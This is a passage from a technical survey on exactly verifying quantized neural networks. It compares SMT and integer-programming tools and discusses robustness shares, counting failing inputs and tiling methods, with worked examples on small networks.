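| | ILP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

On the tasks that the SMT tool could solve, it took 13.7 hours in total, and QVIP took about two and a half minutes. QVIP's speedup ranged from a factor of 24 for the smallest network at ε = 1 to almost 3,900 for the Fashion-MNIST network at ε = 3. For one Fashion-MNIST image, neither tool reached an answer within 24 hours.

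The number of bits affected the two approaches differently. With the bit-vector encoding, Giacobbe and colleagues had found that each additional bit roughly doubled the running time. QVIP, now with 28 threads, solved the following percentages on MNIST networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons:

| Bits | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 45 | 26 | 33 | 75 | 89 |
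| 6 | 96 | 24 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 74 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 8-bit and 10-bit networks were much easier to verify than the 6-bit one, although each additional bit doubles the number of values a neuron can take. Zhang and colleagues found that the hardest radii lie near the robustness boundary, the radius at which an image stops being robust. It is easy to find a proof well below that boundary or a counterexample well above it. Their networks with more bits were also more robust, which probably moved the boundary beyond most of the radii in the table. These results do not contradict those of Giacobbe and colleagues, who quantized one trained network to several bit widths, because each network here was trained separately for its number of bits.

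Mistry and colleagues also compared their MILP encoding with bit-vector methods. On most instances that both could solve, their tool took about a tenth of the time. Their benchmarks include a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, for which the encoding has 278,485 variables.

As with the two SAT solvers, the choice of MILP solver made a large difference. Mistry and colleagues tried three on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The commercial solver Gurobi finished all 500 in 46 seconds, not counting the 17 minutes it took to generate the constraints. Of the two open-source solvers, CBC finished 495 in 27 minutes and GLPK finished only 309. Comparisons of ILP or MILP with SMT therefore also depend on which solvers are used. Both teams compared Gurobi with Boolector, and their results don't show how another pair would have done.

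### The largest networks

Huang and colleagues built a tool, EQV, that calls the exact solver only when methods that need less computation fail. EQV uses a gradient-based search to look for a counterexample. Rounding would make the gradient zero almost everywhere, so EQV rounds values when it runs the network but treats rounding as if it left them unchanged when it computes the gradient. EQV also computes bounds on every neuron, which are sometimes enough to prove the property. If neither method settles the question, EQV puts the bounds into an integer linear program and solves it with Gurobi.

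EQV was also the first exact verifier to model the default quantization scheme of PyTorch, a widely used deep learning framework, including its arbitrary scale factors and zero-points. It therefore checks networks as ordinary developers produce them, not simplified versions.

The largest network in the experiments has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 10 outputs. That is 1,818 neurons, about twice as many as in QVIP's largest network, and roughly 669,000 weights. Huang and colleagues gave each of 100 randomly chosen MNIST images 30 minutes. The percentages that remained without an answer were:

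| Hidden layers | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Two of 100 | 3 | 16 | 37 | 34 |
| Three of 100 | 4 | 49 | 70 | 54 |
| Two of 256 | 8 | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| Two of 512 | 11 | 82 | 92 | 78 |

At radius 4, EQV proved the largest network robust for 88 percent of the images and found a counterexample for 1 percent. At radius 8, it proved robustness for only 16 percent. Depth also made verification harder, since EQV left almost as many images undecided with three layers of 100 neurons as with two layers of 256.

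On the largest network, most answers depended on the two methods that take little computation, the bounds and the search. With five minutes per image at radius 4, the integer program alone timed out on 97 of 100 images. Adding the bounds cut the timeouts to 16, and adding the search as well cut them to 15. At radius 16, the integer program solved no images, even with the bounds. All 22 answers came from the search and were counterexamples, so the tool proved no image robust at that radius.

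Using 20 parallel threads improved efficiency by less than 10 percent, and extending the time limit from 5 to 30 minutes gave EQV only a few more answers. QVIP had gained more from parallel computing on some tasks. For example, on 11 Fashion-MNIST images that the SMT tool could not solve, 28 threads cut QVIP's total time from 993 to 48 seconds.

Huang and colleagues also ran QVIP on two network shapes. On networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at radius 4, QVIP timed out on all 100 images after five minutes each, while EQV timed out on 3. They call the comparison only a rough guide, because QVIP cannot handle PyTorch's scheme and had to use networks with different weights.

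In November 2026, Debbas and colleagues still described exact methods for quantized networks as computationally demanding and hard to scale, and they referred to the SMT and ILP tools above.

How serious this is depends on the application. Henzinger and colleagues note that an image classifier can need more than a billion operations for a single picture, while EQV's largest network needs about 669,000 multiplications. Zhang and colleagues argue that their method is meant for safety-critical devices with few resources, whose networks have few neurons and few bits. The Parkinson's detectors from the first section take 22 measurements as inputs and are much closer to the sizes exact tools can handle.

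## What each verdict establishes, and what it leaves out

Even for a network small enough to check exactly, a yes-or-no verifier decides only whether a failing input exists. How much its user learns depends on the answer. Let N be the number of inputs in the perturbation region and k the number that break the property. The robustness share, as Downing and colleagues define it for local robustness, is the share of inputs that keep the correct classification:

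R = (N − k)/N.

R is 1 if no input fails and 0 if they all do. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) instead use the share of inputs that fail, k/N, which they call the violation rate.

### What the answer means for N inputs

| Verdict | Failing inputs k | Robustness share R | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | exactly 0 | exactly 1 | check a proof, or trust the solver |
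| Satisfiable | 1 to N | 0 to 1 − 1/N | run the network on the counterexample |
| No answer | 0 to N | 0 to 1 | nothing to check |

"Unsatisfiable" means that the number of failures, k, is exactly zero. "Satisfiable" in general rules out only k = 0. For local robustness it also rules out k = N, where N is the number of inputs in the region, because the original input is classified correctly. In a region of a billion inputs, that still allows any number of failures from one to 999,999,999. The count is therefore uncertain only when the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

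A timeout doesn't show whether an image is robust. EQV, the tool from the previous section, proved 16 of 100 images robust on its largest network at radius 8, found counterexamples for 2, and left 82 undecided, so the true number of robust images could be anything from 16 to 98.

Running the network on a counterexample is enough to check it, even if the solver that found it has bugs, but no single run can confirm an "unsatisfiable" answer. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore built a solver that writes a proof of each "unsatisfiable" answer, and a separate, formally verified program to check the proof. The checker confirmed 124 of 125 "unsatisfiable" answers within the time limit. While building it, the team found a bug that made their solver draw wrong conclusions about neurons. They also point out that tools in the annual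 verification competitions have repeatedly given wrong results.

### Networks A and B

Networks A and B from the earlier sections show how much a "satisfiable" can leave open. The solver may return the same counterexample for both, but the full lists of inputs that break h ≤ 1 are very different:

| x1 | A fails if x2 is | B fails if x2 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 |
| 1 | – | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | – | 1 to 4 |
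| 3 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Failures | 4 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| R | 0.84 | 0.32 |

### Why the counterexample is not a typical failure

A counterexample may not be typical of the network's failures, because the solver stops at the first solution it reaches, and its search rules determine which one that is. For example, a SAT solver may set a variable to true because the variable never appears negated in the formula. This is safe when looking for one solution, but the solver then never reaches solutions in which the variable is false.

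Randomizing the search does not remove the bias. *Uniform Solution Sampling Using a Constraint Solver As an Oracle* (2012) illustrates this with the formula "x1 or x2", which has three solutions. Suppose the solver picks a variable at random and gives it a random value. If that value is false, the other variable must be true. If it is true, the solver picks the other variable's value at random too. The solution with both variables true then comes up a quarter of the time, and each of the other two comes up three eighths of the time. Under uniform sampling, each solution would come up a third of the time.

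The counterexample need not be the worst failure. For network B, the input (4, 0) gives h = 3, while (4, 4) gives h = 5.

Asking a solver for more counterexamples may produce ones much like the first. According to *SMT(LIA) Sampling with High Diversity* (2025), which deals with formulas over integers, most solvers tend to return similar solutions when a user repeatedly excludes the ones already found. Ten counterexamples from one corner of the region therefore don't show that the failures are concentrated there.

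### Two networks that detect Parkinson's disease

The Parkinson's detectors from the first section show the same problem in trained networks. Besides counting the failures in the example region of 1,089 inputs, Downing and colleagues compared the two networks over 11 regions:

| | One hidden layer of 60 neurons | Two hidden layers of 15 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | 84.21% | 89.47% |
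| Failures in the example region | 12 | 273 |
| R in the example region | 0.989 | 0.749 |
| Average R over 11 regions | 0.904 | 0.954 |
| Lowest R of the 11 regions | 0.427 | 0.749 |

The one-layer network is far better in the example region, but the two-layer network is better on average and in its worst case. Downing and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who may care more about one important input or about the average.

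The example region was probably the two-layer network's worst, since its R equals the lowest value in that column. In the one-layer network's worst region, about 57 percent of the inputs fail. There are only 11 regions, and that one accounts for more than half of the network's average failure share, so replacing a single region could change the ranking. The difference in accuracy may also come from a single test recording, since the two figures equal 16/19 and 17/19.

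### The argument for reporting a count

Several research groups argue that a yes-or-no answer gives too little information about a neural network. Their argument depends on how common failures are, how much failing networks differ from one another, and whether those differences matter to the user.

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a paper on counting failures in binarized networks, claims that for local robustness a failing input "almost surely exists". According to *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, some errors near a correctly classified input are to be expected because training is a statistical process. If so, a user could predict the answer "satisfiable" before running the solver and would learn little from it.

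How often this holds depends on the networks and regions. In the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, 835 of the 960 robustness queries on binarized digit classifiers (87 percent) were satisfiable. Downing and colleagues ran 160 tests on Parkinson's networks with 8-bit numbers, letting 11 measurements vary by up to 0.2. No input failed in at least 114 of those tests, so a yes-or-no verifier would have given the complete answer in them. EQV also proved its largest network robust for 88 percent of the images at radius 4. "Almost surely" is therefore too strong as a general claim, although it may be right for large regions or fragile networks.

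Networks that fail verification can differ greatly in how often they fail. In one region of 2.95 billion inputs, Downing and colleagues found exactly 374 failures, about one in eight million. A million random tests would have about an 88 percent chance of missing them all. The two-layer network in the table fails on one input in four in the example region, yet a solver would return "satisfiable" in both cases. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a small real-valued network that fails on 8,951 of 10,201 inputs. They conclude that a yes-or-no verifier cannot help choose between two networks that both fail. This is true for a single region, but a user could still compare how many regions the verifier proves robust for each network.

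A small difference can also reverse a verdict. If one input out of a billion starts to fail, the answer changes from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable", but R falls by only a billionth. Sena and colleagues saw some verdicts flip back and forth as they changed the number of bits, and suspect that the properties being checked in those cases were close to failing.

The dispute is about whether the number of failures matters. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* points out that designers usually claim that a system works with high probability, not that it always works. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) similarly contrasts neural networks with ordinary programs, which should work for all inputs. For neural networks, it says, "the existence of a few counterexamples seems acceptable". Whether they are acceptable depends on what the network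 is used for.

### When one failing input is enough

Downing and colleagues write that a network with more misclassified inputs in a region is more prone to attacks. This is true if the attacker tries inputs at random. In the example region, such an attacker would need about 91 tries on average to find a failure in the one-layer network and 4 in the two-layer network. But an attacker needs only one failing input, and one who has the weights can follow the gradient or run a solver, and may find even a very rare failure quickly.

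Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured how far apart the two kinds of robustness can be. They trained the same image classifier, an ordinary network without quantization, in several ways. Then they measured how often it remained correct under random noise and under AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks:

| Training | Accuracy on unmodified images | Correct under random noise | Correct under AutoAttack |
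|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| With attacked images | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The noise changes each pixel value by up to 0.03, and the noise column covers only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Because the noise is uniform, the column effectively estimates the average R. Training with random noise raised this estimate above 99 percent but gave no protection against AutoAttack. The network trained on attacked images scored only half a point higher under noise, yet withstood AutoAttack on almost half of the images. A high R is therefore poor evidence of security unless it is exactly 1, and an "unsatisfiable" verdict is enough to establish that.

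Other uses also require zero failures. If an implanted pump must never deliver more than a certain dose, its developer needs to know whether any allowed input leads to a larger dose. A single counterexample is enough to reject the network. A quantitative verifier could answer the same question, since a count of 0 means the same as "unsatisfiable", but it would keep counting unnecessarily after the first failure. It may also run out of time. In one region, Downing and colleagues' tool had found 10,179 failures when its time ran out, so R could be at most 0.9999974. An unfinished count of 0 would not have shown whether any failures exist.

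A count of violations can still be useful after the network has failed. Marzari and colleagues suggest using the violation rate to guide further training. They also suggest listing the failing inputs so that a separate safety mechanism can block them, which requires the full list rather than one example.

The case for counting failures is stronger when a system faces no attacker. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case analysis suits security, while reliability only requires keeping the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold. The 374 failures in 2.95 billion inputs might be tolerable in such a system, but 273 in 1,089 probably would not be.

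### Inputs that are not equally likely

Whether R measures the risk in practice depends on which inputs actually occur. R gives every input in the region the same weight, but real inputs are rarely spread so evenly. If p(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, the probability of a failure within the region is

P(failure) = Σ p(x), summed over all failing inputs x.

The probability of failure equals 1 − R only if every p(x) is 1/N. An "unsatisfiable" verdict means that this probability is zero, whatever the values of p(x). A "satisfiable" verdict gives no lower limit above zero, since the failing inputs might never occur.

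If x2 is always 0 in use, networks A and B compute the same function. If x1 is also equally likely to be any value from 0 to 4, each network fails in two cases out of five, although their R values are 0.84 and 0.32. B can never fail less often than A, whatever inputs occur in use, because every input that breaks the property for A also breaks it for B. The counts for the Parkinson's networks, 12 and 273, don't establish a similar order. The network with 12 failures could fail more often in use if those 12 lie among realistic voice measurements and the other network's 273 lie among combinations that no human voice produces.

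*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* states that its counts assume equal probabilities and suggests weighted counting as an extension. Zhao recommends choosing weights that match the system's operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Somebody has to estimate that profile, and an error in the estimate carries over to the result.

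Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue in *BDD4BNN* that quantitative guarantees are essential for certifying some vehicle components against safety standards. R alone is not such a guarantee, because it describes one region around one input, while standards such as IEC 61508 set limits for a whole system, for instance on its probability of failure each time it is called upon. To calculate that probability from R, an engineer also needs results for many other regions, the probability of each region, and an account of what the rest of the system does when the network is wrong. Zhao calls finding a rigorous method for this an open research question.

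### How the region and the property affect R

A larger region can make R rise, even though it can only add failures. Take network A and the input (3, 1), which meets h ≤ 1:

| Radius | Inputs in the region | Failures | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 25 | 4 | 0.84 |

From radius 1 on, each larger region adds only inputs that meet the property, so R rises while the number of failures stays the same. Zhang and colleagues mention in *BDD4BNN* that the failing share need not grow steadily with the radius. The yes-or-no verdict is simpler, since a property that fails in one region also fails in every region that contains it. R values are comparable only if the regions match, because anyone could raise R by adding inputs that meet the property.

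Even with matching regions, the ranking of networks may depend on the radius. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* compares four binarized classifiers on black-and-white digits of 10 by 10 pixels. With up to two flipped pixels, the most accurate network failed on an average of 13 percent of the inputs, and the second least accurate on 16 percent. With exactly five flipped pixels, the most accurate network had the highest failure rate, at 39 percent, and the least accurate had the lowest, at 22 percent. These figures are rough because the tool guaranteed each count only to within a factor of 1.8, with 80 percent confidence, and for the 39 percent figure it timed out on 17 of the 30 images.

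R also counts every misclassification equally, although some do more harm than others. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang and colleagues give the example that mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable, but mistaking a tree for a car is not. They therefore also count the failures for each wrong class separately. A yes-or-no verifier can make this distinction too if its user changes the negated property to require that the network outputs one dangerous class t, instead of any wrong class. An "unsatisfiable" verdict then proves that no input in the region is classified as t, even if many are misclassified in harmless ways.

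## What many yes-or-no queries can add up to

A user can run a yes-or-no verifier many times, changing the limit in the property, the region or the starting input between runs. From the combined answers, the user can measure quantities that a single answer can't determine, but usually not the share of inputs that fail.

### The largest gap between two outputs

Giacobbe and colleagues used repeated queries to find the largest gender gap in their predictor of mathematics scores, which run from 0 to 100. If s and t are "twins", students who differ only in gender, the query for a limit β is

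s_i = t_i for every feature i except gender ∧ s_gender ≠ t_gender ∧ u = f(s) ∧ v = f(t) ∧ |u − v| > β.

A solution is a pair of twins whose scores differ by more than β. The team raised β until the solver answered "unsatisfiable", which proves that no twins differ by more than that. They did this for five bit widths:

| Bits | Mean test error | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.46 | 22 |
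| 7 | 4.14 | 17 |
| 8 | 4.37 | 16 |
| 9 | 4.38 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 15 |

The solver also produced twins up to 21 points apart. Only the 6-bit network allows a gap that large, so its largest gap lies between 21 and 22 points. The test error hardly changes from 6 to 10 bits, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the growing bias.

In the training data, men scored 68.73 on average and women 63.63, a difference of 5.1 points. The gaps in the table are about three to four times as large, but they are worst cases over all possible twins, including combinations of features that may not occur in any real student. A network could have a gap of 22 points for one pair of twins and almost none for the rest.

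Baranowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller predictor that had 6 inputs and 16 hidden neurons and used 8-bit numbers. They found the limit by binary search. This works because a property that holds for one β also holds for every larger one, so a query in the middle of the remaining range rules out half of it. For whole-number limits from 0 to 100, seven queries are enough, while raising β from 0 to 22 in steps of one takes 23.

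Their search ended with "satisfiable" at 11.5 points and "unsatisfiable" at 11.75. Some hypothetical student would therefore lose 11.5 points by being female instead of male, and no student's score would change by 11.75 points. The two teams trained different networks, so the smaller gap is little evidence about the method or the number format.

Networks A and B from the earlier sections show that the largest gap doesn't reveal how the gap varies across inputs. Let x2 represent gender, with 0 and 4 as its only values. In network A, switching x2 changes the output by 2 if x1 is 3 or 4, by 1 if x1 is 2, and not at all if x1 is 0 or 1. In network B, it changes the output by 2 for every x1. A threshold search returns 2 for both networks.

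Giacobbe and colleagues list only a few features for their students, all of them discrete, so it may have been possible to run the network on every pair of twins. That would have given all the gaps, not just the largest.

### The largest safe radius

The limit can also be the size of the perturbation region. Zhang and colleagues used their integer-programming tool QVIP to compute the maximum robustness radius of an image, the largest whole number r for which the network is robust within distance r of the image.

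QVIP tests radius 1 first, and if the network fails there, the answer is 0. Otherwise it tries a larger starting radius and raises it in fixed steps while the network stays robust. A binary search then narrows the range between the last robust radius and the first one with a counterexample. The experiments used a starting radius of 10, so an image with a maximum radius of 9 takes six queries, at radii 1, 10, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The team also tried maximizing the radius directly with the integer-programming solver, but this worked only for small networks.

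Zhang and colleagues ran the search on 100 MNIST images for two networks, each with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, with a limit of two hours per image. It succeeded for 68 images on the 6-bit network, with an average radius of 9, and for 59 images on the 4-bit network, with an average radius of 5. They conclude that the 6-bit network is more robust. The comparison is rough because the averages leave out the images where the search failed, 32 for the 6-bit network and 41 for the 4-bit network, and so cover different sets of images.

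These success rates are far below those for single queries. At fixed radii from 2 to 30, QVIP settled at least 94 percent of the images on the 6-bit network and at least 90 percent on the 4-bit one. The radius search is harder because it has to settle the radii on both sides of the robustness boundary, where queries take longest, and because all the queries for one image share the two hours. An unfinished search can still narrow down the maximum radius. For example, if the network is robust at radius 7 and has a counterexample at radius 10, the maximum is 7, 8 or 9.

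The radius is the distance to the nearest failing input. The robustness share R is 1 up to that distance and less than 1 beyond it, but the radius doesn't show how much less.

### A map made of tiles

Repeated queries give more information about the region R if each covers a different part of it. Baranowski and colleagues did this with a controller for cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The controller is a neural network with four inputs (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) and eight hidden neurons. Its average score was 500 points, the highest possible.

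They divided the range of positions and angles into 64 tiles and let the two speeds vary within limits. For each tile, they used the solver to check whether the controller ever moves left and whether it ever moves right. If one answer is "unsatisfiable", the controller always makes the same move in that tile. If both are "satisfiable", the tile is mixed.

The map showed that the controller relies mainly on the angle. It always moves left when the angle is above one threshold and right when the angle is below another. The pattern was not symmetric, which surprised the team because the task is symmetric. However, the limits they print for the angular speed, −0.02 and 0.2, are not symmetric either. Unless that is a misprint, it could explain part of the pattern.

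Such a map also gives limits on R if the two queries for each tile are whether any input fails and whether any input passes. Let S be the number of inputs in tiles without a failure, F the number in tiles where every input fails, and M the number of mixed tiles. A mixed tile contains at least one input of each kind, so

(S + M)/N ≤ R ≤ 1 − (F + M)/N.

For networks A and B with the property h ≤ 1, take the five values of x1 as tiles of five inputs each:

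| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles without a failure | 3 | 0 |
| Tiles where every input fails | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed tiles | 2 | 3 |
| Limits on R | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| True R | 0.84 | 0.32 |

At most ten queries per network thus prove that A has the higher R. Querying only for failures would not have proved this, because the limits on R would have been 0.60 to 0.92 for A and 0 to 0.80 for B, which overlap.

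With large tiles, M is tiny compared with N, and nearly all the information comes from the tiles that are not mixed. The gap between the two limits is then roughly the share of the region that lies in mixed tiles. Smaller tiles reduce this gap. On a two-dimensional map, halving the sides of the tiles quadruples their number but only about doubles the number on the border between passing and failing inputs, so the gap shrinks by about half. On the cart-pole map, some tiles might stay mixed however small they get, because the right move can also depend on the speeds, which the tiles don't divide.

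The number of tiles grows too fast for this to work with many inputs. Splitting the range of each of 784 pixels in two gives 2^784 tiles, or about 10^236.

Some maps support only the lower limit on R. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a study of a controller that keeps aircraft apart vertically. The study divided the critical situations into cubes, computed a cautious range of safe commands for each cube, and used an SMT solver to check whether the network's command always stays within that range. Each cube was labeled either "verified safe" or "potentially unsafe". Because the ranges are cautious, a "potentially unsafe" cube may contain no unsafe situation, so the number of such cubes does not give an upper limit on R.

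The smallest possible tile is a single input, which can be checked without a solver by running the network on it. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes this for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have only a few inputs. An extra layer in front of the network rounds the inputs to a limited set of values, and the verifier runs the network on every combination. This avoids reasoning about the network's internal computation, and a program that does it can also count the failures.

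### Many internal queries for one verdict

Leading verifiers for real-valued networks also divide the problem into parts, but they use branch and bound to reach a single verdict. A fast, incomplete method computes a score for how safely the network meets the property, and a positive score proves that it does. If the score is negative, the verifier picks a ReLU neuron and splits the problem into one case where the neuron's sum is negative and one where it is not. It repeats this process for each case, which produces a tree. The property holds if every branch of the tree ends with a positive score.

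Along each path, the score usually rises with every split, so it turns positive at some depth. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call that depth the path's boundary point, and they call the boundary points of all the paths together the verdict boundary. Ordinary branch and bound reaches a boundary point by computing the score at every step. Their tool, BMiner, splits several neurons at once, without computing the score at the steps in between.

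One version tries depths 1, 2, 4 and 8 splits further down, and so on, until the score is positive, then finds the exact point by binary search. The other version extrapolates. If the score is −10 at the start and −6 after four splits, it has risen by one per split, so the tool tries depth 10 next. It corrects the estimate with each new score and also finishes with a binary search. Both versions then return to the cases they skipped.

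The shortcut depends on the score rising steadily. With αβ-CROWN, a winner of the annual verification competition, the score never fell along 97 to 99 percent of the paths for four of the five test networks, but along only 72 percent for the fifth. A drop can increase the running time, but it cannot lead to a false proof.

Ren and colleagues tested BMiner on 500 problems with networks that classify digits or small color photographs, and gave each problem 1,000 seconds. Compared with αβ-CROWN, the extrapolating version cut the average time by 17 to 29 percent, depending on the network. The best case was 45 percent faster and the worst 17 percent slower. The other version saved only about 4 percent on average. Adding up the results for the five networks gives:

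| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 |
| αβ-CROWN | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner, doubling steps | 366 | 8 |
| BMiner, extrapolating | 373 | 12 |

Oliva, an earlier tool designed to find counterexamples quickly, proved far fewer properties. BMiner gained most on long paths. In one problem, the extrapolating version computed an average of 6.3 scores on paths of 16 to 40 splits, while the doubling version computed 11.2.

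A verdict boundary consists of depths in a search tree and does not separate passing inputs from failing ones. It would change if the verifier split the neurons in a different order. The proven cases resemble safe tiles, since each covers a set of inputs without a failure. But computing a lower limit on R from them would also require measuring how much of the region each case covers, which BMiner does not do.

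### Robust accuracy

Most experiments in this field repeat one query for many test images and report the share of images that the network classifies correctly and without any possible attack. This share is the robust accuracy. Giacobbe and colleagues compared it with ordinary accuracy on the 244 digits that every method in their study finished in time. The last row gives the whole numbers that match their percentages:

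| | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits | Real-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 73.4% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Robust accuracy | 69.7% | 86.5% | 88.9% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Correct but open to attack | 9 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

The network needs 7 bits to exceed 90 percent standard accuracy, but 9 bits to exceed 90 percent robust accuracy. Someone who chose the bit width by standard accuracy alone would have chosen too few bits to reach that level of robust accuracy. Giacobbe and colleagues report a difference of 3 to 4 points between the two accuracies for all bit widths, although their own figures give 5.3 points at 7 bits.

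The figures combine the experiment's two radii and leave out the other 56 images. If all 56 counted as undecided, the robust accuracy at 10 bits could be anywhere from 74 to 93 percent.

The team also tried a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with 2,238 neurons and a test accuracy of 98.56 percent. At 6 bits, they proved the network robust on 99 percent of the tested images, in a median time of 3 hours and 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every query timed out.

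Robust accuracy is the share of test images around which no input fails, which is 86.5 percent at 7 bits. It is easy to confuse with R, which is also a percentage concerning robustness but describes the inputs around a single image. Robust accuracy would be the same whether each of the 13 images that are correctly classified but open to attack had one failing input around it or an enormous number.

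However, every robust image has an R of 1, so the average R over the 244 images is at least 86.5 percent. The exact average depends on the R values of the images that are not robust.

### Listing every counterexample

A user who wants the exact number of failures can exclude each counterexample and call the solver again. If the solver has returned x1 = 4 and x2 = 0 for network A, two more lines at the end of the query make it look for a different input:

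```
(assert (or (distinct x1 (_ bv4 9)) (distinct x2 (_ bv0 9))))
(check-sat)
```

The new condition requires at least one input to change. It doesn't need to include the other variables, because the inputs determine them. The user repeats this until the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

With k failing inputs, the procedure takes k + 1 calls, one for each failure and one to prove there are no more. That makes 5 calls for network A and 18 for network B. For the two Parkinson's detectors in the example region, it would take 13 and 274 calls.

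The effort therefore grows with the number of failures. If a region contains a billion inputs, a quarter of them fail, and each call takes one second, the procedure takes about eight years. Stopping after j counterexamples proves only that R is at most 1 − j/N, a bound that is usually close to 1.

Combining this procedure with tiles can save many calls. In network B, one query can prove that every input with x1 = 3 or x1 = 4 fails, so the user can count those ten inputs and exclude them together. Some counting tools run this kind of loop internally.

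### At least m failures in one query

A single formula can express the yes-or-no question of whether at least m inputs fail. The construction below is an original derivation, not a published method for quantized networks. It extends the two-copy formula for twins, and the general form that Giacobbe and colleagues give for verification problems allows any number of networks.

Let X_1 to X_m stand for m complete inputs, each with its own copy of the network. The formula requires

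φ(X_i) ∧ Y_i = f(X_i) ∧ ¬ψ(Y_i) for every i from 1 to m, and

X_i ≠ X_j for every pair i < j.

Any solution contains m different failing inputs. Conversely, if at least m inputs fail, any m of them form a solution. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when k ≥ m. If it is unsatisfiable, at most m − 1 inputs fail, so R is at least 1 − (m − 1)/N. With m = 1, the formula is the ordinary query. The inequalities between the inputs are necessary because the solver could otherwise use the same counterexample m times.

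With m = 5, the formula is unsatisfiable for network A, which has 4 failures, and satisfiable for network B, which has 17. One query for each network is enough to tell them apart. A binary search over m would give each network's exact number of failures in at most five queries, because there are 26 possible counts, from 0 to 25.

The m(m − 1)/2 inequalities are not the main obstacle, because m − 1 comparisons can replace them. One can read the bits of each input as a single number and require X_1 < X_2 < … < X_m. This also stops the solver from exploring the same set of inputs in every order. For network A with m = 4, it reduces the number of solutions from 24 to 1.

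The copies of the network make the formula too large. The digit classifier with 890 neurons has up to 52,544 products of a weight and an unknown value, so 100 copies could have more than five million. Proving that the two-layer Parkinson's network fails on exactly 273 of the 1,089 inputs would require one formula with 273 copies and another with 274, whereas running the network on all 1,089 inputs would give the same count. In the region of 2.95 billion inputs, a query for a failure share of one percent would need 29.5 million copies. Around a handwritten digit, even with ε = 1, the same query would need at least 10^234 copies.

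The same problem arises outside neural networks. *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah, 2019) studies limits on how many runs of a system may stand in a certain relation to each other. For example, if a password checker may leak at most c bits of information, an observer must not be able to distinguish more than 2^c different outputs. The paper proves that standard logic can express such limits, with n runs for "at least n" and n + 1 runs for "at most n". A 10-bit limit allows at most 1,024 distinguishable outputs, so the usual algorithm has to track 1,025 copies of the system at once.

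Finkbeiner and colleagues avoid the copies with an algorithm that describes the system once, counts the runs that meet the condition and compares the count with the limit. The memory it needs grows only with the number of digits in the limit, and their prototype was much faster than existing model checkers on problems such as the password checker.

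## Counting the failing inputs exactly

Each failing input corresponds to exactly one solution of the query for a failing input, so a formula with one copy of the network is enough to determine the number of failures, k. Model counting computes how many solutions a formula has instead of looking for one. Running it on this query gives k, and dividing k by the size of the region gives 1 − R.

Counting a formula's solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Setting every variable to true satisfies any Boolean formula without negations, but *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* notes that counting all the solutions of such a formula is still intractable. The same hardness applies to quantized networks, because the network built from a Boolean formula in the section on complexity outputs 1 for exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. A fast way to count that network's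 failing inputs would therefore also be a fast way to count the formula's solutions.

### Three cases for every neuron

Downing and colleagues present their tool VerQ2 as the first quantitative verifier for quantized networks with more than one bit per value. It uses symbolic execution, which leaves a program's inputs unknown and follows every path the computation can take. At each branching point, it adds the condition for the chosen branch to a list called the path condition. An input takes that path if and only if it meets every condition on the list.

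In a quantized network, the branches come from the clamp. VerQ2 goes through the neurons layer by layer and considers three cases for each: the rounded sum is at or below the lower limit, at or above the upper limit, or between them. In the first two cases, the neuron's value is the limit reached or passed. In the third, it is a new integer variable, which rounding inequalities relate to the sum. The experiments used 8-bit numbers with four fractional bits, so the upper limit is 7.9375 and the lower limit is 0 for hidden neurons and −8 for output neurons.

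Before following a branch, VerQ2 uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether any input in the region can reach it. After the last neuron on each path, VerQ2 adds the negated property to the path condition and counts the solutions. It then sums the counts from all the paths.

Network A from the earlier sections has only one neuron, h = clamp(⌊(3·x1 − 2·x2)/4⌋, 0, 7), so the tree has one level. VerQ2 itself rounds to the nearest value, but the method is the same. With s for the weighted sum and h ≤ 1 as the property, the cases are:

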